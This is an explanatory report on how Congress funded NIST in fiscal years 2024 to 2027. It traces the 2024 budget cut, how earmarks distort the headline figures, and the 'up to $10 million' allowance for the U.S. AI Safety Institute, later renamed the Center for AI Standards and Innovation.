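# The 2024 Cut to NIST's Budget and the First Funding of the U.S. AI Safety Institute

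## How Congress funds NIST, and what the agency was asked to do on AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement and standards agency of the U.S. Department of Commerce. In November 2023 the Biden administration asked it to set up a new unit, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, to test and evaluate advanced AI. Four months later Congress cut NIST's budget, and in the same law let the agency spend up to $10 million on the institute out of money it was already getting. The effect of that decision depends on some little-known rules of federal budgeting.

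### The agency and its three accounts

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. Its laboratories in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado, produce the calibrations, test methods and reference data that let one company's measurements agree with another's. It is not a regulator, and companies mostly follow its standards by choice. At the start of 2024 it had about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion, according to Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* (2024).

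That budget reaches NIST through three accounts, described in the Congressional Research Service report *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (Sargent, 2022). The research account, formally Scientific and Technical Research and Services, pays for the laboratories and for NIST's work on AI. Industrial Technology Services pays for programs outside the agency, mainly a network of centers that advise small manufacturers. Construction of Research Facilities pays for buildings and repairs. For fiscal year 2022, which ended on 30 September 2022, Congress put $850.0 million into the research account, $174.5 million into industrial services and $205.6 million into construction.

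Of the $205.6 million for construction, $125.6 million was earmarks, money that Congress had assigned to named outside projects and that only passed through NIST's books. The agency had $80 million for its own buildings. A change in NIST's total budget can therefore come largely from earmarks, with little change in funding for the laboratories.

### From the President's request to a law

Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, through twelve regular spending bills. *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff, 2021) explains that a separate subcommittee drafts each bill. The bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies funds NIST. In the House, the Appropriations subcommittee of the same name (the House CJS Subcommittee) drafts it. Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican, chaired the subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, and Matt Cartwright, a Pennsylvania Democrat, was its ranking member,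 the senior member of the minority party.

In the textbook version a bill goes through these steps:

1. The President sends Congress a budget request, usually in the first months of the year, for the fiscal year that starts on 1 October.
2. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees split the available total among their subcommittees, and each subcommittee drafts a bill that fits its share.
3. The full committee amends the draft and votes on it.
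4. The whole chamber debates the bill and votes.
5. House and Senate negotiators settle on a single text, either in a formal conference committee or by sending amendments back and forth.
6. Both chambers pass that text and the President signs it.

In practice, congressional leaders often combine many of the twelve bills into one law, called an omnibus, or a few of them into a smaller one, called a minibus. When Congress misses the October deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's funding level.

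The second step matters most for a small agency. A subcommittee works under a ceiling, so any extra money for NIST has to come from something else in the bill. NIST competes for that total with NASA, the National Science Foundation, the weather service, the FBI and the federal prisons. The House draft for fiscal year 2024 came to $58.7 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*.

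The same document shows that the President requested less than $5 million more for NIST than its 2023 total. Compared with 2023, the request was about $42 million higher for the research account and $163 million higher for industrial services, but some $200 million lower for construction. Presidents do not normally request money for Congress's earmarks, so a drop of that kind is to be expected and need not mean a plan to neglect NIST's buildings.

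### Authorizing a sum and appropriating it

Two House committees handle NIST's funding, and news reports often confuse their work. The House Science Committee writes authorizing laws, which create programs and set the sums that Congress may later provide. These laws don't provide the money themselves. That requires an appropriation, the legal authority to draw on the Treasury, which the House CJS Subcommittee writes.

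The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 both appropriated and authorized money. It appropriated about $50 billion for semiconductor programs at the Commerce Department, to be spent over several years, and NIST had a large role in running them. It also authorized sums for NIST's ordinary accounts, including $979.1 million for research in 2023 and $1,047.6 million in 2024, rising to $1,283.4 million in 2027. These authorized sums were targets, and NIST would receive the money only if appropriators chose to provide it each year.

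Congress had also appropriated less for NIST than it authorized in earlier years. Laws passed in 2007 and 2010 authorized enough money to double the budgets for NIST's laboratories and construction, the first over seven years and the second over eleven. Sargent found that appropriations for those accounts rose by 42.3 percent between 2006 and 2016, or 3.6 percent a year.

### What the words of a spending law require

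A spending law usually gives an agency a lump sum per account and few instructions. Alongside the law, the Appropriations Committees publish an explanatory statement of how agencies should divide the money. Neither chamber votes on the statement and the President does not sign it, so on its own it has no legal force. Stiff gives an example from 2013, when Congress appropriated $500,000 for a review of how the FBI had carried out the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. In the explanatory statement, the committees told the FBI to report the results to them. Plaintiffs who thought the report had ignored new evidence went to court and lost. The judge held that the law had funded a review and that the statement could not add a duty to report on it.

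Congress can make such instructions binding by referring to them in the law itself. In a spending law for 2008, for instance, it provided $179.8 million for economic development grants on the terms "specified in the explanatory statement". The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, quoted this language in a decision on seven such provisions and concluded that the agencies had to follow the instructions.

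Without such a reference, the agency has wide discretion. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts could not review how an agency divides a lump sum among lawful purposes. The case arose after the Indian Health Service closed a program for children in the Southwest and moved the money to a national one. The Court added that an agency that ignores Congress's expectations may face political consequences. Agencies seldom take that risk, since the committee whose wishes they ignored would draft their next budget.

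Where Congress does name a sum, small differences in wording decide what the agency must do with it. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), the standard handbook, works through a $1 million appropriation for construction in which Congress singles out $100,000 for renovating offices:

- If Congress writes "not to exceed $100,000", the figure is a ceiling. The agency may spend less on offices, or nothing, and use the remainder for other construction.
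- If it writes "not less than $100,000", the figure is a floor. The agency may spend more on offices, but it cannot move any unspent part of the $100,000 to other work.

"Up to" ordinarily sets a maximum, and "no less than" sets a minimum. A maximum does not necessarily require an agency to spend anything. In 2002, for example, Congress allowed the State Department "not more than" $34 million for the United Nations Population Fund, and in GAO's view the law did not require the department to give the fund anything.

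"Within the funds provided" means that the agency has to find the named sum in the total it already has, with no new money added. A laboratory director who reads "up to $10 million, within the funds provided" may take up to $10 million from other projects, but she is not required to. If her account is shrinking at the same time, spending that amount leaves even less for the other projects.

### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

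On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. He gave some tasks to NIST by name and others to the Commerce Department, its parent. Several concern generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. The main ones, from the text in the Federal Register (2023), were these:

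| Deadline | Task | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days (27 April 2024) | Start work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, to make misuse harder | NIST |
| 240 days (26 June 2024) | Report on ways to label, detect and trace AI-generated content | Commerce |
| 270 days (26 July 2024) | Generative-AI companions to two existing NIST guides, on AI risk and on secure software | NIST |
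| 270 days | Guidelines for red-team tests, and help in making testing environments available | NIST |
| 270 days | An initiative on benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity | NIST |
| 270 days | A plan for promoting AI standards abroad | Commerce |

The red-teaming guidelines had more weight than NIST's usual voluntary advice because another section of the order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government how those models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. NIST would not enforce this requirement, which initially covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

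The administration announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November, two days after the order, as Nextgov's *Commerce launches new safe AI center* (2023) reported. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris were in Britain that week for an international summit on AI safety. The Department of Commerce (2023) assigned the institute to lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It was also to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide testing environments for researchers, and cooperate with Britain's new institute.

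Neither the order nor the institute came with new money. A President cannot appropriate funds by executive order, so Biden's order directed agencies to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". The department attached no budget to the institute when it announced it. By then, the President's request for fiscal year 2024 was more than half a year old, and Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, had testified on NIST's budget in May 2023. The request included $5 million for AI research, part of a $20 million increase for emerging technologies, but the administration had drawn it up before either the order or the institute existed. The government was also running on a continuing resolution. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* notes that the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies such as NIST to commit more money than Congress has given them.

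### The early warnings about money

Doubts about whether NIST could afford all this surfaced within a week. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, had studied the agency's needs. He said in Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI or falls short* (2023) that NIST would need about $10 million "just to set up the institute" and added, "They don't have that money yet." He also expected the agency to have to double its team of AI experts, to 40 people, and doubted that it could match what AI companies pay. The CHIPS and Science Act had let NIST set special salaries for up to 15 specialists, but capped them at the Vice President's salary.

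Kaushik's $10 million was one outside expert's estimate, quoted without a breakdown. Four senators asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for the same amount in January 2024, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024).

NIST also had longstanding repairs to fund. In February 2023, a National Academies study ordered by Congress found that many of the agency's laboratories could not hold temperature and humidity steady or guarantee a stable power supply. Congress funds such repairs through NIST's construction account, so they did not compete directly with AI research, but they did compete for the same subcommittee's attention and for room under the same spending ceiling.

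In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about its plans to award grants through the institute. The same month, Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI advisor, told a conference that the executive order's July date was "an almost impossible deadline". Asked about the remark in AP's *Insider Q&A* in January, she stood by it but said she had "quickly added" that NIST had faced such challenges before. She also said the agency was not starting from nothing, because a public working group had been drafting guidelines since June. Her team then numbered "more than a dozen" and was growing. At least the main documents met the deadline. Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024) reports that the Commerce Department published its guidance on red-teaming, secure software and generative-AI risk on 26 July 2024, the day it was due.

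Tabassi's complaint was about time, while most of the public complaints about money came from outside NIST, some from people with a stake in the outcome. Varun Krovi, who told Government Executive that NIST's funding would "pale in comparison" with its duties, handled government relations for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. Heather West, of the law firm Venable, expected that "the resource constraints will become very clear at some point". NIST's spokespeople did not answer Roll Call's question about seeking more funds and declined to comment to Government Executive. When AP asked Tabassi whether the budget would grow with the AI work, she replied that "Congress writes the checks for us" and that NIST had been grateful for its support.

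## How the cut came about and how large it was

When the Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, committees in both chambers had already drafted NIST's budget for fiscal year 2024. The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its bill, S. 2321, on 13 July 2023, and the House CJS Subcommittee finished its bill a day later. Both bills proposed a smaller total for NIST than in 2023, but slightly more for the agency's own research. Research funding was cut only in the final agreement between the two chambers, in March 2024.

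### The House and Senate drafts

The House subcommittee proposed $1,476.9 million for NIST, $150.3 million, or 9 percent, less than in 2023. Its bill, which Rogers introduced as H.R. 5893, would have raised the research account by $66.9 million, to $1,019.9 million, and industrial services by $25 million. It would have cut only the construction account, from $462.3 million to $220 million.

Congress earmarked $332.3 million of the 2023 construction account for projects outside NIST, according to NIST's *President's FY 2024 Budget Request To Congress*. That left the agency $130 million for its own repairs and projects. The House subcommittee listed no outside construction projects for 2024. If it intended none, its draft would have given NIST $90 million more for its own buildings than in 2023, even though the total account was $242 million smaller.

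Earmarks distort the House research figure in the opposite direction. The $1,019.9 million included $118.5 million for "Scientific and Technical Research Projects", and the House Appropriations Committee told NIST to oversee these projects as it would "any other external partners". The Senate committee attached nearly the same instruction to its own list of earmarks, so the House projects were very probably earmarks too. Without them, the House subcommittee offered $901.4 million for NIST's own research, against $890.5 million in 2023, which reduces the increase from 7 percent to about 1 percent.

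The House subcommittee set a floor of $15 million for AI and a separate floor of $20 million for "critical and emerging technologies". In the NIST section of its explanatory materials, the subcommittee praised the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to managing the risks of AI systems, but did not mention the AI Safety Institute. The materials have a printing date of 31 October 2023, the day before the administration announced the institute.

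The Senate's draft was a little less generous overall. In its report on the *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023), the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended $1,447.8 million for NIST. This included $1,021.3 million for research, of which $118.8 million was earmarks. The remaining $902.5 million for NIST's own research was almost exactly what the House subcommittee offered. For AI, the committee recommended "up to the fiscal year 2023 enacted level", which capped funding at the previous year's amount. It proposed $214.5 million for construction, with $134.3 million for NIST's own buildings and $80.2 million for outside projects, such as a $28 million aerospace training hub at Kansas State University Salina.

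The chambers disagreed more sharply about climate work. The House subcommittee refused to support NIST's greenhouse gas measurements program, while the Senate committee protected it.

### The failed vote of November 2023

The House never voted on H.R. 5893. The full Appropriations Committee never took up the subcommittee's draft, according to *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2024). Republican leaders still tried to bring the bill to the floor, but they first had to pass a rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate. The rule failed on 15 November by 198 to 225, with 19 Republicans and 206 Democrats voting against it (House Republican Cloakroom, 2023).

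The Republican rebels' reasons had little to do with science, and none of the objections reported in Roll Call's *House heads home after defeat of rule for Iran, spending bills* (2023) concerned NIST. Hard-line conservatives thought that a 9 percent cut to the FBI did not go far enough, and they were angry that the House had passed a stopgap spending bill without cuts the day before. The same rule covered a bill on frozen Iranian assets, and some objected that it allowed no amendments to that bill. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican on the Appropriations Committee, complained that the spending bill "really skipped the approps process". Some Republican centrists thought the spending bill was too conservative, and party leaders had not expected enough votes to pass it.

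The House therefore went into negotiations with a draft that neither its full Appropriations Committee nor the chamber had approved.

### The spending caps

The negotiators were also bound by an earlier deal. In spring 2023 the Republican-controlled House agreed to raise the debt limit, the legal ceiling on federal borrowing, in exchange for caps on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. The resulting law, the Fiscal Responsibility Act, together with a verbal side agreement, held total non-defense spending roughly flat in 2024 and allowed a 1 percent rise in 2025 (Ambrose, 2024, *Science Agencies Squeezed Under Budget Caps for FY24 and FY25*, American Institute of Physics).

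The Senate committee wrote in its report that it had made "difficult but necessary decisions" to stay within the law's limits. When the final figures came out in March, Ambrose (2024) observed in *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget* that science programs had often lost out to other priorities.

But the caps applied to government-wide totals and did not determine NIST's share. According to the summary of the final bill in the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2024 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2024*, the bill's non-defense resources were 3 percent below 2023, while NIST's total fell by 10 percent. The Energy Department's Office of Science, which is funded through a different bill, received 1.7 percent more under the same caps. The caps explain why NIST was unlikely to get a large increase, but not why its budget fell by a much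 larger percentage than the bill's non-defense total.

The spending caps may explain part of the loss in construction funding. Emergency spending generally falls outside such caps, and the Senate committee had labeled $50 million of NIST's construction funding that way. In the final law, Congress labeled $2.0 billion of the Commerce, Justice and Science bill as emergency spending, but none of it went to NIST, according to James' list. NIST's money for its own construction ended up about $46 million below the Senate draft, close to the $50 million the committee had labeled as emergency spending.

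### The final figures

Congress published the agreed text in early March 2024 as part of a package of six spending bills, and President Biden signed it on 9 March. The table, in millions of dollars, separates earmarks from the money NIST could use for its own work.

| | 2022 | 2023 | House draft | Senate draft | 2024 law |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Research account | 850.0 | 953.0 | 1,019.9 | 1,021.3 | 1,080.0 |
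| Earmarks in it | 37.6 | 62.5 | 118.5 | 118.8 | 222.8 |
| **NIST's own research** | **812.4** | **890.5** | **901.4** | **902.5** | **857.2** |
| Industrial services | 174.5 | 212.0 | 237.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction account | 205.6 | 462.3 | 220.0 | 214.5 | 168.0 |
| Earmarks in it | 125.6 | 332.3 | none listed | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| **NIST's own construction** | **80.0** | **130.0** | **220.0** | **134.3** | **87.8** |
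| NIST total | 1,230.1 | 1,627.3 | 1,476.9 | 1,447.8 | 1,460.0 |
| **Total without earmarks** | **1,066.9** | **1,232.5** | **1,358.4** | **1,248.8** | **1,157.0** |

Construction earmarks for 2024 came to $80.2 million, the same amount as in the Senate draft. That figure comes from subtracting the earmarks in the research account from the $303 million that Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* counted across the agency's accounts.

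NIST's total budget fell by $167.3 million between 2023 and 2024. More than half of the drop, $91.8 million, came from earmarks. The agency's own money fell by $75.5 million, with $33.3 million cut from research and $42.2 million from construction. Funding for industrial services stayed level.

The headline figures are misleading because they include earmarks. The research account grew by $127 million, or 13 percent, and James lists it among the few Commerce Department accounts that Congress increased. But earmarks in the account grew by $160 million, so NIST had less for its laboratories than the year before. Ambrose notes that Congress has funded many science-related earmarks through NIST's budget since it brought earmarks back in 2021. Senators alone accounted for $218 million of the 2024 earmarks, by Axios' count.

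### Who caused the cut

The House subcommittee's draft provided $44 million more for NIST's own research than the final law did. If the draft contained no construction earmarks, it would have given NIST about $200 million more for its own work than the agency received. The loss in the laboratories is therefore hard to trace to the draft, although the draft's total for NIST was 9 percent below 2023 and close to the final total.

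The subcommittee's overall total is not good evidence of pressure on NIST either. The House draft totals $58.7 billion, compared with the $71.7 billion the Senate committee reports for its own bill, but most of the difference seems to come from a House plan to take back $22.0 billion from the Internal Revenue Service, which would have offset other spending. Leaving out such offsets, James finds $82.3 billion of new money in the House draft and $84.9 billion in the Senate bill, a gap of about 3 percent.

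House Republicans as a party had more influence through the caps. They had started 2023 aiming to return federal spending to its 2022 level, according to the *FY24 Budget Update* from the Computing Research Association, a group of university departments and companies. The debt-limit deal gave them a freeze instead. Democrats on the House Science Committee later blamed Republicans for the cut, while the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, called the result a "bipartisan, bicameral agreement". Both descriptions have some basis, since Republicans had demanded the caps and members of both parties negotiated the spending law under them.

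The cut to NIST's own research first appears in that final agreement. Compared with either draft, the negotiators put about $60 million more into the research account but $104 million more into its earmarks, which left about $45 million less for NIST's own research. The House and Senate lists of research earmarks add up to $237.3 million, not far above the final $222.8 million, so the negotiators probably kept most of both lists. The House-Senate agreement is therefore the most direct cause of the cut, and the caps are the reason the negotiators had so little money to divide. These figures don't prove that the earmarks took money from the laboratories, because without them Congress might have made the whole account smaller. It is not publicly known who proposed the lower figure for NIST, or why.

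### Why reports give different percentages

News reports in March 2024 put the cut at between 4 and nearly 12 percent. The figures vary depending on whether they count earmarks and whether they include money that Congress gave NIST in 2023 on top of its regular budget.

| What the figure compares | 2023 ($ million) | 2024 ($ million) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NIST's own research | 890.5 | 857.2 | −3.7% |
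| Whole agency, without earmarks | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | −6.1% |
| The same, with $27 million of extra 2023 money | 1,259.5 | 1,157.0 | −8.1% |
| Whole agency, with earmarks | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | −10.3% |
| The same, with $27 million of extra 2023 money | 1,654.3 | 1,460.0 | −11.7% |

FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* reported that the research account, excluding earmarks, fell from $890 million to $857 million, which gives the 4 percent figure. CRA compared the two totals and got 10.4 percent, slightly more than the exact result because it used rounded figures. It also warned that the earmarks made any such comparison "very difficult".

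FedScoop also reported a cut of "nearly 12 percent" to the whole agency. Kaushik, the science-policy analyst who had estimated the institute's setup costs, used the same figure in Axios' *Congress misses the mark on science and tech funding* (2024). Neither article includes the calculation, and the figure does not match a cut from NIST's regular 2023 budget. The 2023 total used for the comparison probably included part of a supplemental appropriation, money that Congress adds outside the regular bills. In a disaster-relief act that accompanied the regular 2023 budget, Congress gave NIST another $67 million: $40 million for research and $27 million for industrial services. Adding the $27 million to the 2023 total makes the cut 11.7 percent. Adding all $67 million would make it 13.8 percent, which none of these reports gives.

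FedScoop's figure for the National Science Foundation supports this reading. The reported cut of 8.3 percent is correct only if the foundation's 2023 supplement of about $1 billion counts as part of its budget. Without the supplement, the foundation's funding rose by 2.5 percent.

The same $27 million appears to explain the 8 percent figure that Ambrose reported for NIST without earmarks. He also wrote that Congress had raised NIST's budget by 18 percent the year before. That figure is correct only if the $27 million is included, since the regular budget alone rose 15.5 percent. It is less clear why anyone would count the $27 million but leave out the $40 million. They may have seen the industrial money as ordinary program funding and the research money as one-off disaster work.

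The 6 percent cut in the table is the most consistent measure of the change in NIST's own spending power, because it compares regular budgets and leaves out money for outside projects. Within that total, funding for NIST's own research fell by 4 percent, funding for industrial services did not change, and money for the agency's own construction and repairs fell by about a third, from $130.0 million to $87.8 million. The construction account as a whole fell by 64 percent, mainly because it contained far fewer earmarks.

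A Senate Republican aide told FedScoop that NIST's research funding had risen sharply in 2023 and, even after the cut, was still higher than in 2022. Excluding earmarks, Congress raised research funding by $78.1 million in 2023 and cut it by $33.3 million in 2024. That left NIST with 5.5 percent more for its own research than in 2022, before inflation. In those two years the agency had also taken on the work that Biden's executive order assigned to it.

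## The $10 million for the institute: request, wording and later budgets

During negotiations over the 2024 spending bills, members of both parties asked for $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute. Congress responded by letting NIST spend up to that amount from its existing funding. The same figure appeared again in the 2026 budget, when the institute had a new name and a different President was in office.

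### The two letters

On 5 January 2024 four senators asked Jeanne Shaheen and Jerry Moran, the leaders of the Senate subcommittee that drafts NIST's budget, for $10 million to establish the institute. In their letter (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024), they called it a "cost-effective" way for the United States to keep its lead in AI. The four were Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Maria Cantwell of Washington.

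The senators gave no breakdown of the sum. They did write that it was their "understanding" how NIST would use it, so they or their staff had probably asked the agency. They expected NIST to speed up its work on testing environments and to:

- hire experts in red-teaming and in "capability evaluation", which means measuring what an AI system can do
- help set up a Joint Research Center to work on evaluation methods and AI safety
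- support the institute's consortium, through which companies and other outside groups would take part in its work

The senators treated the sum as a start, and described it as "initial funding".

Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led a House letter, which Stevens' office announced on 22 February. The Democrats Zoe Lofgren and Ted Lieu and the Republicans James Baird and Tom Kean joined them. The six members gave the same three main uses for the money as the Senate letter and repeated whole sentences from it, but they asked for an "additional" $10 million, according to the office's *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Congress published the final spending agreement within two weeks of the announcement.

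### What the clause allowed

In the explanatory statement for the 2024 law, the negotiators wrote: "Within the funds provided, up to $10,000,000 is available" for the institute. This was a maximum and added nothing to NIST's total, so NIST could have complied by spending any amount up to $10 million on the institute, or nothing at all.

NIST probably didn't need the permission, because AI was already part of its research and *Lincoln v. Vigil* lets agencies decide how to divide a lump-sum appropriation. The appropriators mainly used this sentence to signal that they accepted the institute and how much of the research account they were willing to let it use.

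After the cut, NIST had $857.2 million for its own research, and $10 million is about 1.2 percent of that. If NIST spent the full $10 million on the institute, it had $847.2 million left for other research. That was $43.3 million, or 4.9 percent, less than its whole research budget in 2023, compared with a 3.7 percent cut to the research budget overall. If Congress had added the $10 million on top, the other programs could have kept the full $857.2 million.

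This calculation overstates the loss to other programs because it treats everything the institute did as new work. The senators expected the institute to build on work "already underway within NIST", and Tabassi's team had been working on AI guidelines before the institute existed. Where NIST moved existing AI projects into the institute, the other laboratories lost nothing, but NIST also gained no new testing capacity. All the money for new hires and contracts had to come from other work in a shrinking account. A Democratic staffer on the House Science Committee warned in March 2024, speaking to FedScoop, that other areas of NIST's research could be cut.

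The agreement came closer to the Senate letter than to the House one. The senators had asked the appropriators to include $10 million for the institute, without specifying that it should be added to NIST's existing budget. The statement includes that figure, but only as a maximum. The House members had asked for additional money and got none. Both groups probably wanted additional money, since the senators expected "additional staff" and the letters were companions, and in that case Congress met neither request.

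The senators still welcomed the result, praising the inclusion of "$10 million in initial funding", without the words "up to", in a 7 March press release from the Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was more exact, announcing "up to $10 million" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* and presenting it as a down payment.

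### What the institute had to spend

In July 2024, the Technology Modernization Fund gave NIST $10 million for AI evaluation, separate from NIST's regular budget. The General Services Administration (GSA) manages the fund, which pays for technology projects at federal agencies. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) directly links the money to the AI Safety Institute, which was to use it to build evaluation tools, test models and their safeguards, and write guidance. Locascio, NIST's director, said the money came "at a pivotal time" for the institute.

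The institute got about what the House members had requested, four months late and from a different source. The grant was a one-time sum, and its stated purpose, helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, was narrower than the institute's whole mission. NIST also appears to owe part of it back, since the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists a repayment status of 20 percent. The money came from the American Rescue Plan, the pandemic relief law of 2021. The fund's undated project page lists $6.2 million of the $10 million as obligated, meaning NIST had committed it through contracts, salaries and the like.

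There seems to be no public figure for what the institute spent from the research account in 2024, or for how many people worked there. NIST reports its AI work as a single budget line, which also covers AI research outside the institute. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives these amounts for the whole line, with staff in full-time equivalents, a measure that counts two half-time employees as one:

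| Fiscal year | New money ($ million) | Obligated or planned ($ million) | Staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 51.0 | 38.2 | 67 |
| 2026 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 82 |
| 2027 (request) | 73.0 | 73.0 | 111 |

NIST left a quarter of its 2025 AI money uncommitted that year, so a shortage of appropriations can't have been the only limit on its AI work. One possible reason the money went uncommitted is that Congress settled the 2025 budget only in March 2025, almost halfway through the fiscal year. NIST can carry unspent research funds forward, and it planned to commit $14.0 million more in 2026 than that year's new appropriation.

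For the institute itself, the submission gives only a budget figure, an "existing base" of $11 million before the increase requested for 2027. NIST does not explain why this is $1 million above the $10 million ceiling. The figure suggests that NIST has used roughly the full amount Congress allowed, though it shows what was budgeted rather than what was spent.

### The budgets for 2025 and 2026

Biden sent Congress his 2025 budget days after he signed the 2024 law. He asked for $47.7 million more for AI at NIST, nearly five times the ceiling Congress had just set for the institute. Congress did not provide the increase. It passed a full-year continuing resolution instead of a regular spending bill for fiscal year 2025.

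That stopgap carried the 2024 cut into a second year. NIST again had $857.2 million for its own research and $1,157.0 million for the whole agency, the same amounts as in 2024 excluding earmarks. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two agency officials, lists no earmarks for 2025, so NIST's total budget that year was all its own money.

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 appropriations law on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). By then the administration had renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the law's explanatory statement, Congress set aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand its AI work through the center, according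 to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice, and Science Bill*.

The $55 million was a minimum, so NIST could not move any of it to quantum research or building materials. NIST put $56.0 million into the AI line. The center's $10 million was still a maximum, and Congress had not adjusted it for inflation since first setting it two years earlier. Congress therefore protected funding for NIST's AI work as a whole but did not guarantee the center any part of it.

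As in 2024, the headline figures for 2026 make NIST's funding look better than it is. The Senate Appropriations Committee announced that it had rejected the administration's proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, and was investing $1.25 billion in research instead. Federal Budget IQ reported an increase of $392 million for the research account. But earmarks took up $405.3 million of the account, more than the entire increase, so funding for NIST's own research fell by $13.3 million, to $843.9 million. That was still a much smaller cut than the administration had proposed.

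In NIST's division of the money for 2026, AI gained $5.0 million, quantum research $28.0 million, and biotechnology $16.3 million. Core metrology, the basic science of measurement, lost $56.8 million, about 15 percent. The staffer who spoke to FedScoop in 2024 had worried about this kind of trade within the account, though AI was a small part of it.

### The proposals for 2027

For 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's own research to $729.2 million and to more than double the center's budget. AI is the only program that would get an increase. Fundamental and applied metrology would lose $52.9 million, and quantum research would lose $29.5 million. AI would make up 10 percent of NIST's own research budget, up from 6 percent in 2025.

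NIST gives two figures for the center's increase. In the budget submission, the center's funding rises by $16 million, to $27 million, while Gates and Szakal give an increase of $17 million, to $28 million. The difference seems to come from whether the 2026 starting point is adjusted for inflation. NIST's AI line was $56.0 million that year, or $56.9 million after the adjustment, and the request would bring it to $73.0 million.

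Of the $16 million, the center would spend $11 million on rapidly testing new American and foreign models for weaknesses and national security threats. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST planned 34 new positions, including AI evaluation scientists and two "senior cyber offense specialists". Most of the scientists would earn either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Salaries and benefits would make up just under a third of the increase in the first year, and much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and communications.

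The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Rogers still chaired the subcommittee that drafted it. The bill would give NIST's own research slightly less than the administration requested. The table compares the proposals with the earlier laws, in millions of dollars.

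| | Research account | Earmarks in it | NIST's own research | Change from 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 law | 953.0 | 62.5 | 890.5 | |
| 2024 law | 1,080.0 | 222.8 | 857.2 | −3.7% |
| 2025 law | 857.2 | 0.0 | 857.2 | −3.7% |
| 2026 law | 1,249.2 | 405.3 | 843.9 | −5.2% |
| 2027 request | 729.2 | 0.0 | 729.2 | −18.1% |
| 2027 House bill | 1,000.0 | 274.6 | 725.4 | −18.5% |

The 2024 cut looks small compared with the 2027 proposals. When the Senate aide defended it in March 2024, NIST's own research budget was still above its 2022 level of $812.4 million. Either 2027 proposal would put that budget more than 10 percent below the 2022 level, before adjusting for inflation. In their summary *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the bill's cut at $119 million below 2026 and called the bill an attack on America's scientific competitiveness.

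The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts NIST's total in the Senate draft at $1.1 billion, between the administration's request of $854 million and the House bill's $1.3 billion. The House total includes $274.6 million of earmarks. The Senate summary does not list earmarks separately, so it is hard to tell which chamber's bill would leave more for NIST's own work. Neither this summary nor the House Democrats' summary gives an amount for the center.

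In mid-June 2026, NIST's budget office still listed the House and Senate bills as in progress, with negotiations between the chambers to follow. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October. On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

### The center in late 2026

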